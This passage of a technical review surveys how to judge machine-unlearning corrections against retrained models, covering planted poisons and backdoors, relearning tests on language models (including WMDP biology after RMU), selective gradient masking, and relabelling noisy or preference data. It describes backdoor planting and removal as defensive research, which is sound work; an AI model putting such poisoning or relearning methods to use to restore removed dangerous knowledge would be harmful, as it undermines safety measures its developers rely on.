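Dolgova and colleagues also show why erasing features may not be enough. In their artificial example, an easy shortcut predicts the right label throughout the data. A harder pattern predicts the right label in most of the data but the wrong one in a small group of examples, where its strength is set so that its effects in the two groups cancel out. A model trained on everything learns only the shortcut, while a model retrained without the small group learns mainly the harder pattern. To match the retrained model, a correction would have to learn a pattern the original model never had, and gradient ascent can take almost as long as retraining to do this. Such exact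 cancellation is unlikely in real data, but in the image experiments, some features also appeared only after retraining.

### Planted effects

When experimenters poison the data themselves, they know in advance what effect to look for. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight correction methods the complete list of poisoned examples, so the feasible and oracle retrained models were the same. Each method could use up to a tenth of the original training computation.

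One kind of poison lowers a model's overall accuracy. With 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned this way, the uncorrected model scored 69.6% and the retrained model 89.2%. Further training on only the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, closing 87% of the gap. The same method typically failed against poison that makes a model misclassify a few chosen pictures, even though overall accuracy was still good. None of the eight methods matched retraining on every kind of poison.

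Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a harmless poison that serves purely as a test. They added faint random noise to 1.5% of the training images and left the labels alone. This hardly affects accuracy but leaves a trace in the model. To find it, they took the clean version of each image and calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise the loss fastest. They then checked how well this direction lines up with the noise they had added:

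trace = (gradient · noise) / (noise level × length of the gradient)

A model that never trained on the noise is unrelated to it, so the traces scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The experimenter therefore knows what a retrained model would score without training one. An average clearly above zero means the noise still influences the model. An ordinary membership attack had made most of the corrections look successful, but in the image classifier the noise test found remaining influence after every correction.

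The experimenter has to plant the noise before training, so the test cannot help with data that is already in a model. A correction that removes the noise may still fail on other data. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison is hard to remove because it shifts the weights further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that training on clean data barely affects. Their experiments with simple linear models support both explanations.

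### Relearning

A relearning test trains the corrected model a little further, often on part of the removed data, and measures how quickly the removed knowledge or ability comes back. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the test as common for language models and reports that many corrected models quickly regain much of what they had lost.

The clearest experiment comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the difference was close to zero. By any measure based on those outputs, the correction would have been almost perfect. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the imitating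 model learned it much faster than the oracle.

A third model, which started from random weights and also learned to imitate the oracle, relearned Korean at about the oracle's speed. Imitation therefore did not cause the difference, and the bilingual model's old weights must have kept something useful for Korean that did not show in its outputs. Lee and colleagues got the same result with models that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. They tried several learning rates for each model and compared the fastest recoveries, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

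Relearning is a less reliable test when there is no retrained model for comparison. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that the test can teach a model what it is supposed to detect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and used a language model released before TOFU existed, which could not have known about those authors. After training on some of the questions, the model did significantly better on questions about other authors. Facts about one invented person can't reveal facts about another, so the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. A tester who saw only the improvement might have concluded that the model already knew about these authors.

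This problem also affects tests that take some care to avoid it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the relearning data give no direct information about the test questions. The TOFU experiment met that condition with respect to the facts, but accuracy still rose.

Feng and colleagues found the same problem with prompts. Some testers search for a string of text that makes a corrected model answer correctly when placed before each question. A string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to record the answers that one such attack got right. Feng and colleagues optimised a string on a copy of a model that had memorised the test questions, then used it on the original, which had not been corrected. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The answer format also matters. With another model, a similar attack reached 53.9% when the model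 had to pick a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write out the answer.

Their warning does not undermine the experiment with Korean, because the oracle was trained on the same new text and only the bilingual model learned unusually fast. The warning does apply to a well-known result about the correction method RMU, which Feng and colleagues cite. After the correction, a model scored 29.9% on the biology questions in WMDP, and further training on just five harmless examples raised this to 62.4%, almost the original 64.4%. Five examples can hardly contain that much biology, so most of the recovery probably comes from knowledge the model already had. Measuring how much would require giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge.

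Yong and colleagues did so with image classifiers, using five pictures of the removed class. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90% accuracy on that class, after 44–48 epochs. The models corrected with SSD took 25–35 epochs and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes, which fits the leftover similarity in their features. Another method, SCRUB, took only 4–5 epochs, but its accuracy on all other classes fell to zero, so it was probably just giving every picture the same label. A method called Amnesiac never recovered in the time allowed, which is also a failure to match the retrained models, since most of them did recover. They ran each correction only three times, so the exact speeds are uncertain.

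### What a match allows one to conclude

If a corrected model clearly differs from the retrained model on any of these measures, by more than retraining noise, the correction did not reproduce retraining. A match supports a narrower conclusion, and only if the untouched model would have failed the same test.

| Measure | What a match with retrained models supports | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
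| Accuracy | The model gets about the right number of answers right | Which answers are wrong, and the model's confidence |
| Truth ratio | The model prefers these right answers to these wrong ones about as much as it should | Other wordings, and what the model writes when asked |
| FADE | The model writes similar answers to these prompts | Other prompts, and behaviour after further training |
| Membership inference | This attack cannot pick out the removed examples | The result of a stronger attack, or of one aimed at vulnerable examples |
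| Internal features | The model represents these inputs much as retrained models do | Anything the similarity measure ignores, and the head |
| Planted effects | The correction removed this particular effect | The effects of other data |
| Relearning | With this training, the model regains the ability no faster or slower than one that never had it | Recovery with other data or more training |

How much of this testing a developer needs depends on who will have access to the model. If people can only send it questions and nobody will train it again, comparing its answers with the retrained model's and running a strong membership attack cover most of the differences they could notice. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can continue the training, and the Korean experiment shows that matching outputs then offer little protection. The same applies when a company corrects a model and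 keeps training it, because further training may unintentionally restore the removed ability.

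## Retraining when only some of the bad data is known

In the poisoning experiments described above, Pawelczyk and colleagues gave every correction a complete list of the poisoned examples. Developers rarely have one. They inspect a sample of the data or run a detector over it, and the bad examples they miss stay in the retain set R. A model retrained on R learns from those examples again, so a correction could match that model perfectly and still leave the damage in place.

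Judging a correction then requires two references. One is the feasible retrained model, which a developer would get by retraining today. The other is the oracle, which is the model the developer wants. Papers don't always separate the two. For example, de Santana and Cordeiro used the data flagged by a noise filter as their forget set, yet they call the model retrained on the rest "ideal".

### The discovery rate

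The share of the bad data that the developer has found is the discovery rate:

α = |F| / |B|

Goel and colleagues, who formalised this problem in 2024, assume that F contains no good examples and is a random sample of B. A developer could get such a sample by carefully checking a random part of the data. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, checking 5,000 would find about 50 of them, so α would be about 0.1 and about 450 poisoned images would stay in R.

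They score a correction on two kinds of new input. Corrected accuracy is the share of right answers on inputs of the affected kind, such as pictures with the attacker's trigger. Retained accuracy is the share of right answers on all other inputs. The oracle's accuracy is the target for both. A method can be summarised by the lowest discovery rate at which its corrected accuracy reaches, say, 90% of the oracle's.

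Membership inference is of little use here, because nobody needs to hide that the poisoned images were in the data. It could even be misleading. Triantafillou and colleagues point out in their paper on unlearning and untraining that an attack may find no trace of the examples in F while the model still has the behaviour it learned from them.

### Eighty percent was not enough

Goel and colleagues planted a backdoor (the white patch that makes a model answer "class zero") in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PCam, which contains lymph node scans labelled by whether they show metastatic cancer. In separate tests, they swapped labels between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and between maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. They manipulated 1% of the training data, except in the cat and dog test, which needed 10% for a clear effect. They varied α from 10% to 100%.

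On the CIFAR backdoors, retraining did not improve the model when the developer had found less than 80% of the poisoned images. Even finding 80% was not enough to remove the effect, because the model still learned the trigger from the 100 poisoned images left among 49,600 (0.2%). Fine-tuning on R also did poorly, as expected of a method that approximates retraining. With swapped labels, retraining improved the model steadily as α rose.

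Removing the known bad images changes almost nothing if the model can still learn the same trigger from enough of the others. When less than 80% of the bad images are known, the untouched model therefore already behaves much like Train(R) on pictures with the trigger, and leaving the backdoor in place would be close to correct by the standard of exact unlearning. The gap recovered is also useless with the feasible model as the reference, because the gap between that model and the untouched one is about zero, but it still works with the oracle as the reference.

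One correction did much better than retraining on the backdoor. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), the method that weakens the weights most important to the forget set, calculates a ratio for each weight:

r = sensitivity of the loss on F to this weight / sensitivity of the loss on R to this weight

If r exceeds a chosen threshold, SSD divides the weight by an amount proportional to r. It does no further training and took under 2 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. When only 10% of the poisoned images (about 50) had been found, SSD restored the corrected accuracy.

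But SSD also lowered retained accuracy by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while none of the other methods lowered it in the backdoor tests. On swapped labels, SSD did not improve corrected accuracy at any discovery rate.

The ratios suggest why. For the backdoor, a few weights had r as high as 800, so SSD could weaken those and leave most others alone. For the swapped labels, no weight reached 200. The confusion between cats and dogs is apparently spread over many weights, and the model probably needs many of them to recognise either animal.

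SSD is also very sensitive to its settings. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations in each case and kept the one that did best on validation accuracy and the number of examples in F that changed class. They used three seeds, which is few given how much Lanyon and colleagues found the method's results to vary between training runs. The experiment shows that 50 examples can be enough to remove a backdoor, but a developer could not rely on this.

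On PCam, retraining again failed until most of the poison was known, and SSD again worked when little of it was known. But SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set, also did well here. PCam has only two classes, so moving away from the wrong answer leads to the right one.

Later results are less consistent. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* describes a method, RELOAD, that takes one step of gradient ascent, resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set and fine-tunes on R. RELOAD reached high corrected accuracy on CIFAR-10 when only 10 of 100 poisoned images had been found, which is surprising because the fine-tuning data still contained the other 90. On the CIFAR-100 backdoor, Bad Teacher beat RELOAD, although Goel and colleagues had found Bad Teacher poor at removing both backdoors and swapped labels. The ranking of these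 methods evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

### REM

The discovery rate alone cannot explain why SSD removes a backdoor but not swapped labels. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, add a second axis, the regularity of the corruption, or how much the bad examples resemble one another. Random labelling errors have low regularity, because knowing one error does not help predict another. A backdoor has high regularity, because every poisoned image has the same patch and the same wrong label. Labels swapped between two classes fall in between.

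The harm that undiscovered examples do in retraining depends on how regular the errors are. A wrong label on one photograph mostly affects the model's answer for that photograph, so finding 80% of random errors prevents roughly 80% of the harm. But a few training images with a backdoor trigger affect the model's answer for every picture that contains the trigger. Each existing method handled only part of this range. Potion, a successor to SSD, worked well on backdoors but ruined the model when the errors were random.

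REM aims to cover the whole range. It accepts that the model will meet undiscovered bad examples again during repair, and tries to control where in the network their effect ends up:

1. It adds new neurons with random weights to the trained network.
2. It trains the original part of the network away from the wrong labels of the found examples, until that part gives fewer than 20% of them their wrong label. This step uses only F, so undiscovered examples cannot reinforce the corruption, but the network also gets worse at its ordinary task.
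3. It repairs the network by training on all the data, including the bad examples with their wrong labels. Every example passes through the whole original part and through a random fifth of the new neurons. The found bad examples all share the same fifth, which becomes a channel for whatever they have in common. Meanwhile, REM keeps pushing the original part away from their wrong labels.
4. After up to ten rounds of removal and repair, it deletes the new neurons.

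Each undiscovered poisoned image has its own random path through the new neurons, and on average only a fifth of that path overlaps with the shared channel. Schoepf and colleagues call these crude paths the main limitation. Even so, in a test with half of the poisoned images found, the original part of the network gave the attacker's label to about 10% of poisoned images, down from 99%. With ten classes, 10% is chance level.

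The tests covered random errors, swapped labels and a backdoor, each at ten discovery rates from 10% to 100%. The score multiplies accuracy on clean test images by the share of bad training images that the model now labels correctly, so a method that ruins clean accuracy scores poorly. The table gives averages over all three kinds of corruption and all ten rates.

| Data | Untouched | Retrained on R | Gradient ascent | REM |
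|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 bad images | 31.7 | 48.5 | 55.5 | 73.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers), 1,000 bad images | 51.0 | 56.4 | 67.1 | 73.3 |
| Imagenette (photographs), 100 bad images | 24.7 | 51.5 | 38.1 | 61.0 |

REM took about 11% of the original training time on CIFAR-10. The networks were half the usual size, which helps every method because smaller networks memorise fewer errors. With full-size networks on CIFAR-10, the untouched model scored 13.8, retraining scored 40.4 and REM scored 59.7.

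The retrained column averages over both references, because the retrained model is the oracle at 100% discovery but only a feasible model at the other nine rates. Measured against this average, REM recovered 248% of the gap on CIFAR-10. A model that never saw the bad images should label them correctly about as often as other new images, around 90% of the time and somewhat less for cats and dogs. That would put the oracle's own score at very roughly 80, and REM would then have recovered roughly 85% of the gap. So REM did far better than retraining on the data left after removing the known bad images, but probably not as well as a model that had never seen any of the bad data.

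### Confining the knowledge during training

Undiscovered data causes the same difficulty before training. A developer can filter the training text to keep dangerous knowledge out of a language model, but the model still learns from whatever the filter misses. The resulting model is the same as a feasible retrained model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative to filtering called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The developer has to set up SGTM before training starts, so it isn't a post-hoc correction.

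SGTM reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text marked as unwanted passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights. For text marked as safe, SGTM switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of what they learned.

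Unwanted text that nobody marked is trained on normally, but most of its effect still ends up in the reserved weights. Those weights already predict such text well, so the network relies on them and they receive the larger updates. Shilov and colleagues measured how much leaks into the rest of the network by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unmarked, the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked. A model trained on filtered text would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

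They then trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. A classifier gave each article a single topic, so articles classed as medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. The weak filter removed only articles classed as biology. The strict filter also removed articles classed as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment.

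The losses were converted into compute to make them easier to interpret. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model, trained on all the text, would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute.

| | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Penalty on general topics | about 6% | −10% | −15% |
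| Training steps to relearn biology | 350 | 325 | 350 |

The filters have negative penalties on general topics because the computation freed by filtering was used to train those models on more text about other things. SGTM had a penalty of about 6% on general topics, but it removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. At any given loss on the other topics, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter, so its trade-off was better.

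Each step of the relearning test included 260,000 tokens of biology. An ordinary model corrected with RMU, which disrupts a model's internal representations, regained its old performance in 50 steps, while the SGTM model took seven times as long. SGTM's lead over the weak filter is less meaningful, because the SGTM model was slightly worse in general, which could by itself slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early, to match the SGTM model's loss on general topics, the two took about equally long to relearn biology. The SGTM model also relearned faster at first, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge had been only superficially removed.

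Nobody knows which Wikipedia passages the classifier missed, so this experiment has no oracle. The bilingual experiment allowed a perfect filter, and SGTM came close to that filter's result on Spanish when 1% of the Spanish data was unmarked, but it was worse at English. The models are also too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so Shilov and colleagues relied on loss instead.

### What retraining throws away

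Retraining on R discards the known bad examples, although they are the best evidence of what the undiscovered ones look like. It also discards the old weights, which encode the trigger learned from all 500 poisoned images. SSD worked with only 50 of those images because it used them only to identify the weights that the full 500 had shaped. REM and SGTM use known examples to create a part of the network where the effects of similar examples will collect.

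This depends on the bad examples having something in common that the good ones lack. Random labelling errors have no such pattern, so the known errors can't be used to find the other wrong labels. REM handles these errors instead by giving each photograph its own path through the new neurons. The network can memorise a wrong label there and lose it when REM deletes those neurons.

The subtraction method of Mozafari and colleagues, which needs only freshly corrupted examples, suggests that even random errors leave a usable trace in the weights. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random wrong labels, it recovered 87% of the gap to the oracle for a network pretrained on other images, but only 21% for one trained from scratch. Learning any set of random labels seems to move a pretrained network in a similar direction, which the method can reverse. But using it requires knowing the kind of error. On Clothing1M,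 a set of shop photographs with real labelling mistakes, Mozafari and colleagues guessed that the errors were random and gained 2.8 points, compared with 5.2 from fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled photographs.

The found examples can also point to the wrong pattern, or to only part of the right one. If an attacker used two triggers and the detector finds examples of only one, F contains no information about the other. Triantafillou and colleagues note more generally that an incomplete forget set does not uniquely specify the behaviour to remove. For example, if fifty poisoned images all contain a white patch and show boats, a correction based on them could remove the model's response to the patch or change how it treats pictures of boats. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a random sample, but a real detector tends to find the examples that are easiest to detect.

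A fairer comparison with retraining would include a search for the remaining bad data, since a developer who has seen 50 images with a white patch in the same corner would look for it in the other 49,950 before paying for a new training run. If the search found nearly all the patched images, the feasible model would be almost as good as the oracle, and much of REM's advantage on the backdoor would disappear. Goel and colleagues mention such a search but warn that it may be impossible when the known examples are few and the manipulation is hard to see. The SSD and REM experiments compare each method with retraining that makes no further use of F, so they don't show whether either one beats searching and then retraining.

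## Human relabelling as the standard

A developer who finds a wrong label can delete the example or correct the label. Deletion produces the feasible and oracle retrained models, and correction produces the relabelled model. Using the relabelled model as the standard assumes that somebody can supply the right labels. These labels usually come from human annotators, who also make mistakes.

### Deletion and substitution

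Suppose a training set includes a photograph of a cat with the label "dog". The deletion question is how the model would behave if it had never seen the photograph. The substitution question is how it would behave if the label had said "cat". The gain from relabelling every wrong label is the sum of two parts:

relabelled − untouched = (oracle − untouched) + (relabelled − oracle)

The first bracket is the damage from the wrong labels. The second is what the model learns from the same inputs once they are labelled correctly, which is how a relabelled model can beat the oracle. In the invented example with 5,000 wrong labels, the first was ten points and the second was two.

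The second part can be much larger when the mislabelled examples are unlike the rest. If annotators labelled nearly every hairless cat "dog", the oracle trains on almost no hairless cats, so it may still get them wrong even though it never learned the mistake. The relabelled model trains on all of them with the right label.

The reference should therefore depend on what information the correction method has. If the method knows only which labels are wrong, the oracle is the fair comparison. If it also receives the right labels, it should do better than a model that never used those examples, so the relabelled model is the fair comparison.

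### Human labels as measurements

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement that can be wrong for several reasons:

observed label = true label + item difficulty + annotator bias + situational noise

Item difficulty comes from the example itself. For example, the grammar of "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. Annotator bias is a lasting tendency of one person. Someone without medical knowledge, for instance, might reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures every time they see it. Situational noise varies from one occasion to the next, as when a tired annotator marks a plain fact as false after marking it true the day before.

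Collecting more labels reduces only the mistakes that vary from one label to the next. If three annotators are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of yes-or-no questions. But if all three misread the instructions in the same way, asking a hundred more people with the same instructions won't help. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, propose spending a fifth of a fixed annotation budget on relabelling some examples, even with the same annotator. Their mathematical argument assumes mistakes are rare and independent, though they acknowledge that real mistakes may be correlated.

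High agreement between annotators is weak evidence that their labels are correct. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make this point in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They trace annotation problems to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Annotators can fix an error by checking the example again, but even careful checking can't produce a correct label for an example that doesn't have one.

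Annotators may also disagree because more than one answer is reasonable. For tasks such as recognising hate speech, Chew and colleagues allow each annotator to have a different true label. The relabelled data set D′, and therefore the reference model, then depends on who does the relabelling, so a developer has to say whose judgement the model should reflect.

### When the test repeats the annotators' mistakes

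Wrong labels in the test set can make a worse model look better. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, because it disagrees with all of those labels. A model that copies the annotators' mistakes on 4% of the examples and is right on the rest scores 99%, although it is right on only 96% of the examples.

In general, if e is the share of wrong test labels, c the share of these that the model reproduces, and r the share where it gives the right answer instead, then

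measured score − true accuracy = e · (c − r)

This is 0.05 × (0 − 1), or −5 points, for the perfect model and 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.2), or +3 points, for the model that copies mistakes.

A model cannot learn random mistakes in the test labels, because it never trains on those examples. It can learn systematic ones if the same people labelled the training data, or if other people followed the same misleading instructions. The relabelled baseline is particularly at risk. If the test annotators also relabel the training data, the reference model could score 99% when its true accuracy is 96%. If the untouched model scores 89%, a correction that produced a perfect model would appear to recover only 60% of the gap, because that model would score 95% on a test set with 5% of its labels wrong. The labels used for relabelling and for the final score should therefore come from independent sources.

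Something like this happened in research on word senses, where a system has to choose which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers against three versions of a standard test: the original human labels, an earlier team's corrections, and the paper's own further corrections. SANDWiCH, a specialised system, scored 86.6%, 86.1% and 85.2%, while GPT-5.5, a general-purpose language model, scored 85.4%, 91.8% and 95.6%. SANDWiCH had the best score of any system on the original labels but was about ten points behind GPT-5.5 on the most carefully checked ones, probably in part because it had learned the annotators' habits.

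The last round of corrections could have favoured language models, because variants of GPT-5.5 selected the labels for experts to recheck. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points from those corrections, and SANDWiCH had already lost half a point in the earlier round.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found a larger reversal in tests of whether a text agrees with its source. In samples from four data sets, 6–21% of the labels were wrong. After correction, a small model fine-tuned on other examples from the same data sets fell from second place to eighth out of nine, while GPT-4 rose from third to first. Part of this shift comes from the method, because the experts rechecked only the examples where a group of language models, including GPT-4, disagreed with the original label. Mistakes that those models shared with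 the annotators therefore stayed in the test.

### Relabelling a training corpus

Philippov and colleagues then corrected the training labels in SemCor, a collection of texts in which human annotators had marked the senses of 226,036 words. SemCor is the usual training data for this task. GPT-5.5 relabelled all of these words and chose a different sense for 21.3% of them. Philippov and colleagues retrained three existing systems on the new labels, changing nothing else, and tested them on the two older versions of the test, which this relabelling had not changed. The scores are F1, which equals accuracy here because the systems answer every question.

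| System | Original test labels: before → after | Gain | Corrected test labels: before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 → 81.1 | 3.4 | 77.2 → 83.3 | 6.2 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 → 82.4 | 2.8 | 79.3 → 84.8 | 5.5 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 → 84.1 | 2.4 | 82.3 → 87.6 | 5.3 |

Labels from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from another developer, gave gains of 2.0–2.5 points on the original test labels and 4.2–5.7 on the corrected ones.

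After retraining, all three systems agreed more with the test labels, which people wrote before these language models existed. If the systems had only learned to imitate GPT-5.5's quirks, they should have agreed less. The gains were also larger on the corrected test labels, as one would expect if some of the systems' right answers had been counted as wrong under the original labels.

GPT-5.5 chose the most common sense in 68.1% of cases, compared with 73.7% in the original labels, so it had not just made SemCor more conventional. When trained on its labels, the three systems gained 12–18 points on test words used in a less common sense and lost 0.5–3.3 points on words used in their most common sense. The original annotators had apparently chosen the most common sense too readily, and the systems had learned to do the same.

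This is good evidence that the new labels are better overall, but not that every changed label was wrong. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the disputed examples removed, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from removing the old labels and how much from adding the new ones. Some of it probably comes from the new labels, because half of the changes were from the most common sense to a rarer one, which gave the systems more examples of rare senses. Deleting the disputed examples would have removed the wrong labels but wouldn't have provided those extra examples.

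The systems gained more, 6.8–7.9 points, on the test labels that Philippov and colleagues had corrected themselves. The researchers treat that result only as confirmation, because GPT-5.5 was involved in both relabelling and choosing which test labels to recheck.

### What experts could not settle

To correct the test, three professional lexicographers independently reviewed 363 hard items. They did not see the old label or know which sense a model had chosen, though the interface highlighted senses that earlier annotators or the automated systems had identified as plausible. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the items.

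Fleiss's κ (kappa) summarises such agreement after allowing for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On average, two of the lexicographers agreed on 54.4% of the items. Chance agreement was below 2% because the calculation treats every sense of every word as a separate category. The resulting κ was 0.537, which is usually considered moderate. A stricter calculation, based on how many senses each word has, gives 0.43. These figures apply only to the hard items, which were selected because GPT-5.5's label differed from the existing one.

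A new label required the agreement of at least two of the three lexicographers. They changed 211 labels this way and confirmed 96. Even with careful relabelling, they had to remove the remaining 56 items (15%), because all three disagreed or at least two found no suitable answer. One of these sentences, for example, expressed the wish that political leaders were "mute", but the dictionary listed only the sense of being unable to speak because of deafness.

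Much of the disagreement came from the dictionary's fine distinctions, such as whether "says" in a news report means expressing something in words or declaring an opinion. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, κ rose to 0.740, an increase about twice as large as merging senses at random produced. Where experts can't reproduce a distinction, a correction that doesn't match the relabelled model may still be defensible.

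Replacing the experts with several language models would not solve this. On the 307 items that stayed in the test, three leading models agreed with one another much more than the experts did (average pairwise κ of 0.788, compared with 0.600), but agreed less with the experts. Sometimes all three models made the same mistake. Agreement between two models on a new label is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people, and the similar changes that GPT-5.5 and Gemma made to SemCor matter less than the better scores on human test labels.

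### Retraining on the model's own labels

A model can sometimes improve without anyone supplying better labels. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, trained a model on noisy labels, had it label the same training examples, and retrained it on its own predicted labels. This can work because random mistakes partly cancel out. If a third of the cat photographs have random wrong labels, "cat" is still the most common label for pictures that look like cats, so the model may correctly label many of the photographs that annotators mislabelled.

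They proved that this helps under certain conditions. There are two classes, which a flat boundary separates with some space on either side. Each label is wrong independently with the same probability p, which has to be close to one half. The number of examples n has to lie in a range that depends on d, the number of measurements describing each example. Ignoring constants and the amount of space between the classes, the range is

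d/(1 − 2p)² · ln(d/(1 − 2p)²) ≤ n ≤ d²/(1 − 2p)²

With d = 100 and p = 0.45, n would have to be between about 92,000 and 1,000,000. With too few examples, the first model's answers are no better than the labels it was given. The upper limit may only reflect the method of proof.

Das and colleagues randomly scrambled labels on the CIFAR-10 photographs, as a company might to keep them private. They also tried keeping only examples where the model's label matched the given label. The last three columns show accuracy on new photographs.

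| Given labels correct | Model's labels correct | Trained on given labels | Retrained on all the model's labels | Retrained only where the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 59% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| 57% | 82% | 79.1% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| 77% | 89% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% |

Retraining on all the predicted labels helped in every case, but discarding the disputed examples helped more. The method relied on 5,000 correctly labelled photographs to choose the settings and decide when to stop. It is also unlikely to fix systematic mistakes. If annotators consistently call foxes dogs, the model will learn to do so too, and its predicted labels will repeat the mistake.

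Retraining a model on its own predicted labels is a useful placebo control for human relabelling. If a model retrained on new human labels does no better than one retrained on its own predictions, the annotators' work added nothing that the test can detect.

### Wrong preferences in human feedback

Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to predict these choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A label is wrong when the annotator chose the worse answer, and the apparent remedy is to flip it.

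Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, searched for such mistakes in comparisons Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. An influence function estimates how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the loss on a chosen validation set. The team used a validation set in which the preferred answers were both short and helpful, and flagged the 100 training examples that raised the loss on it the most. These were likely to be cases where annotators had preferred an answer only because it was long.

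When people checked the 100 flagged examples, they judged 47 labels wrong and 38 right, and considered the two answers equally good in the other 15. Among 100 random examples, 13 labels were wrong, 69 were right and 18 were ties. The search was clearly useful, but flipping every flagged label would have corrected 47 and introduced 38 errors.

In a separate experiment, Min and colleagues planted biased labels, then flipped a small number of the most harmful ones and retrained. The reward model became significantly more accurate on validation sets of the kind used to find those labels. The flips therefore had the intended effect on short answers, but a fair test of overall improvement would need comparisons that weren't used to choose the flips.

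### Removing or relabelling

Flipping a label is the same as removing the example and adding it back with the opposite label. With two possible labels, the choice depends mainly on q, the share of flagged labels that are wrong. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and a detector flags 1,000 examples.

| Flagged labels that are wrong (q) | After removal: right / wrong labels | After flipping: right / wrong labels |
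|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,900 / 100 | 9,800 / 200 |
| 47% | 8,470 / 530 | 8,940 / 1,060 |
| 10% (chosen at random) | 8,100 / 900 | 8,200 / 1,800 |

Compared with removing m flagged examples, flipping their labels adds q·m right labels and (1 − q)·m wrong ones. When q is 90%, flipping 1,000 labels adds 900 right labels and 100 wrong ones, which is probably worth it. When q is 10%, flipping nearly doubles the number of wrong labels in the data. Whenever q is below 50%, flipping leaves more wrong labels than doing nothing.

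Experiments broadly fit this pattern. Nahum and colleagues fine-tuned models on their factual-consistency data after either removing or flipping the training labels that language models disputed. Flipping worked better when the language models were very confident. At over 95% confidence, more than two thirds of the disputed labels in the test data were wrong. When the researchers picked examples at random instead, removal worked better because flipping mostly spoiled correct labels.

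The results of Das and colleagues suggest that two thirds is not always enough. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 57% correct labels, their figures imply that the model's labels were right for about 68% of the examples where it disagreed with the given label. Including those examples lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 81.3%. The amount of data may explain the difference. Nahum and colleagues had at most 840 training examples from each data set, so removing one was a greater loss than removing one of 45,000 photographs.

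For preference data, removing suspect pairs of answers usually works better than flipping their labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four data sets. The most successful method treated a pair as suspect if more than half of six reward models scored the answer that the original label had rejected higher than the other. Removing the suspect pairs improved the final language model on all four data sets, as scored by a separate reward model, but flipping their labels made it worse than no cleaning on three. On one data set about safety, the average score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removal and 3.2 after flipping.

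Yeh and Li examined 50 of the suspect pairs and found that some labels had been right, so flipping them did harm. Many other pairs had no good answer to prefer. In some, the user had only said hello, or had asked for product descriptions without giving any details about the products, and both answers were generic or made up. Flipping the label of such a pair only teaches the model to prefer a different bad answer. When all six reward models had to agree before a pair counted as suspect, flipping did about as well as removal, and slightly better on two of the data sets. Yeh and Li had no verified labels with which to check how many of the flags were correct, so the comparison depends on the separate reward model's scores.

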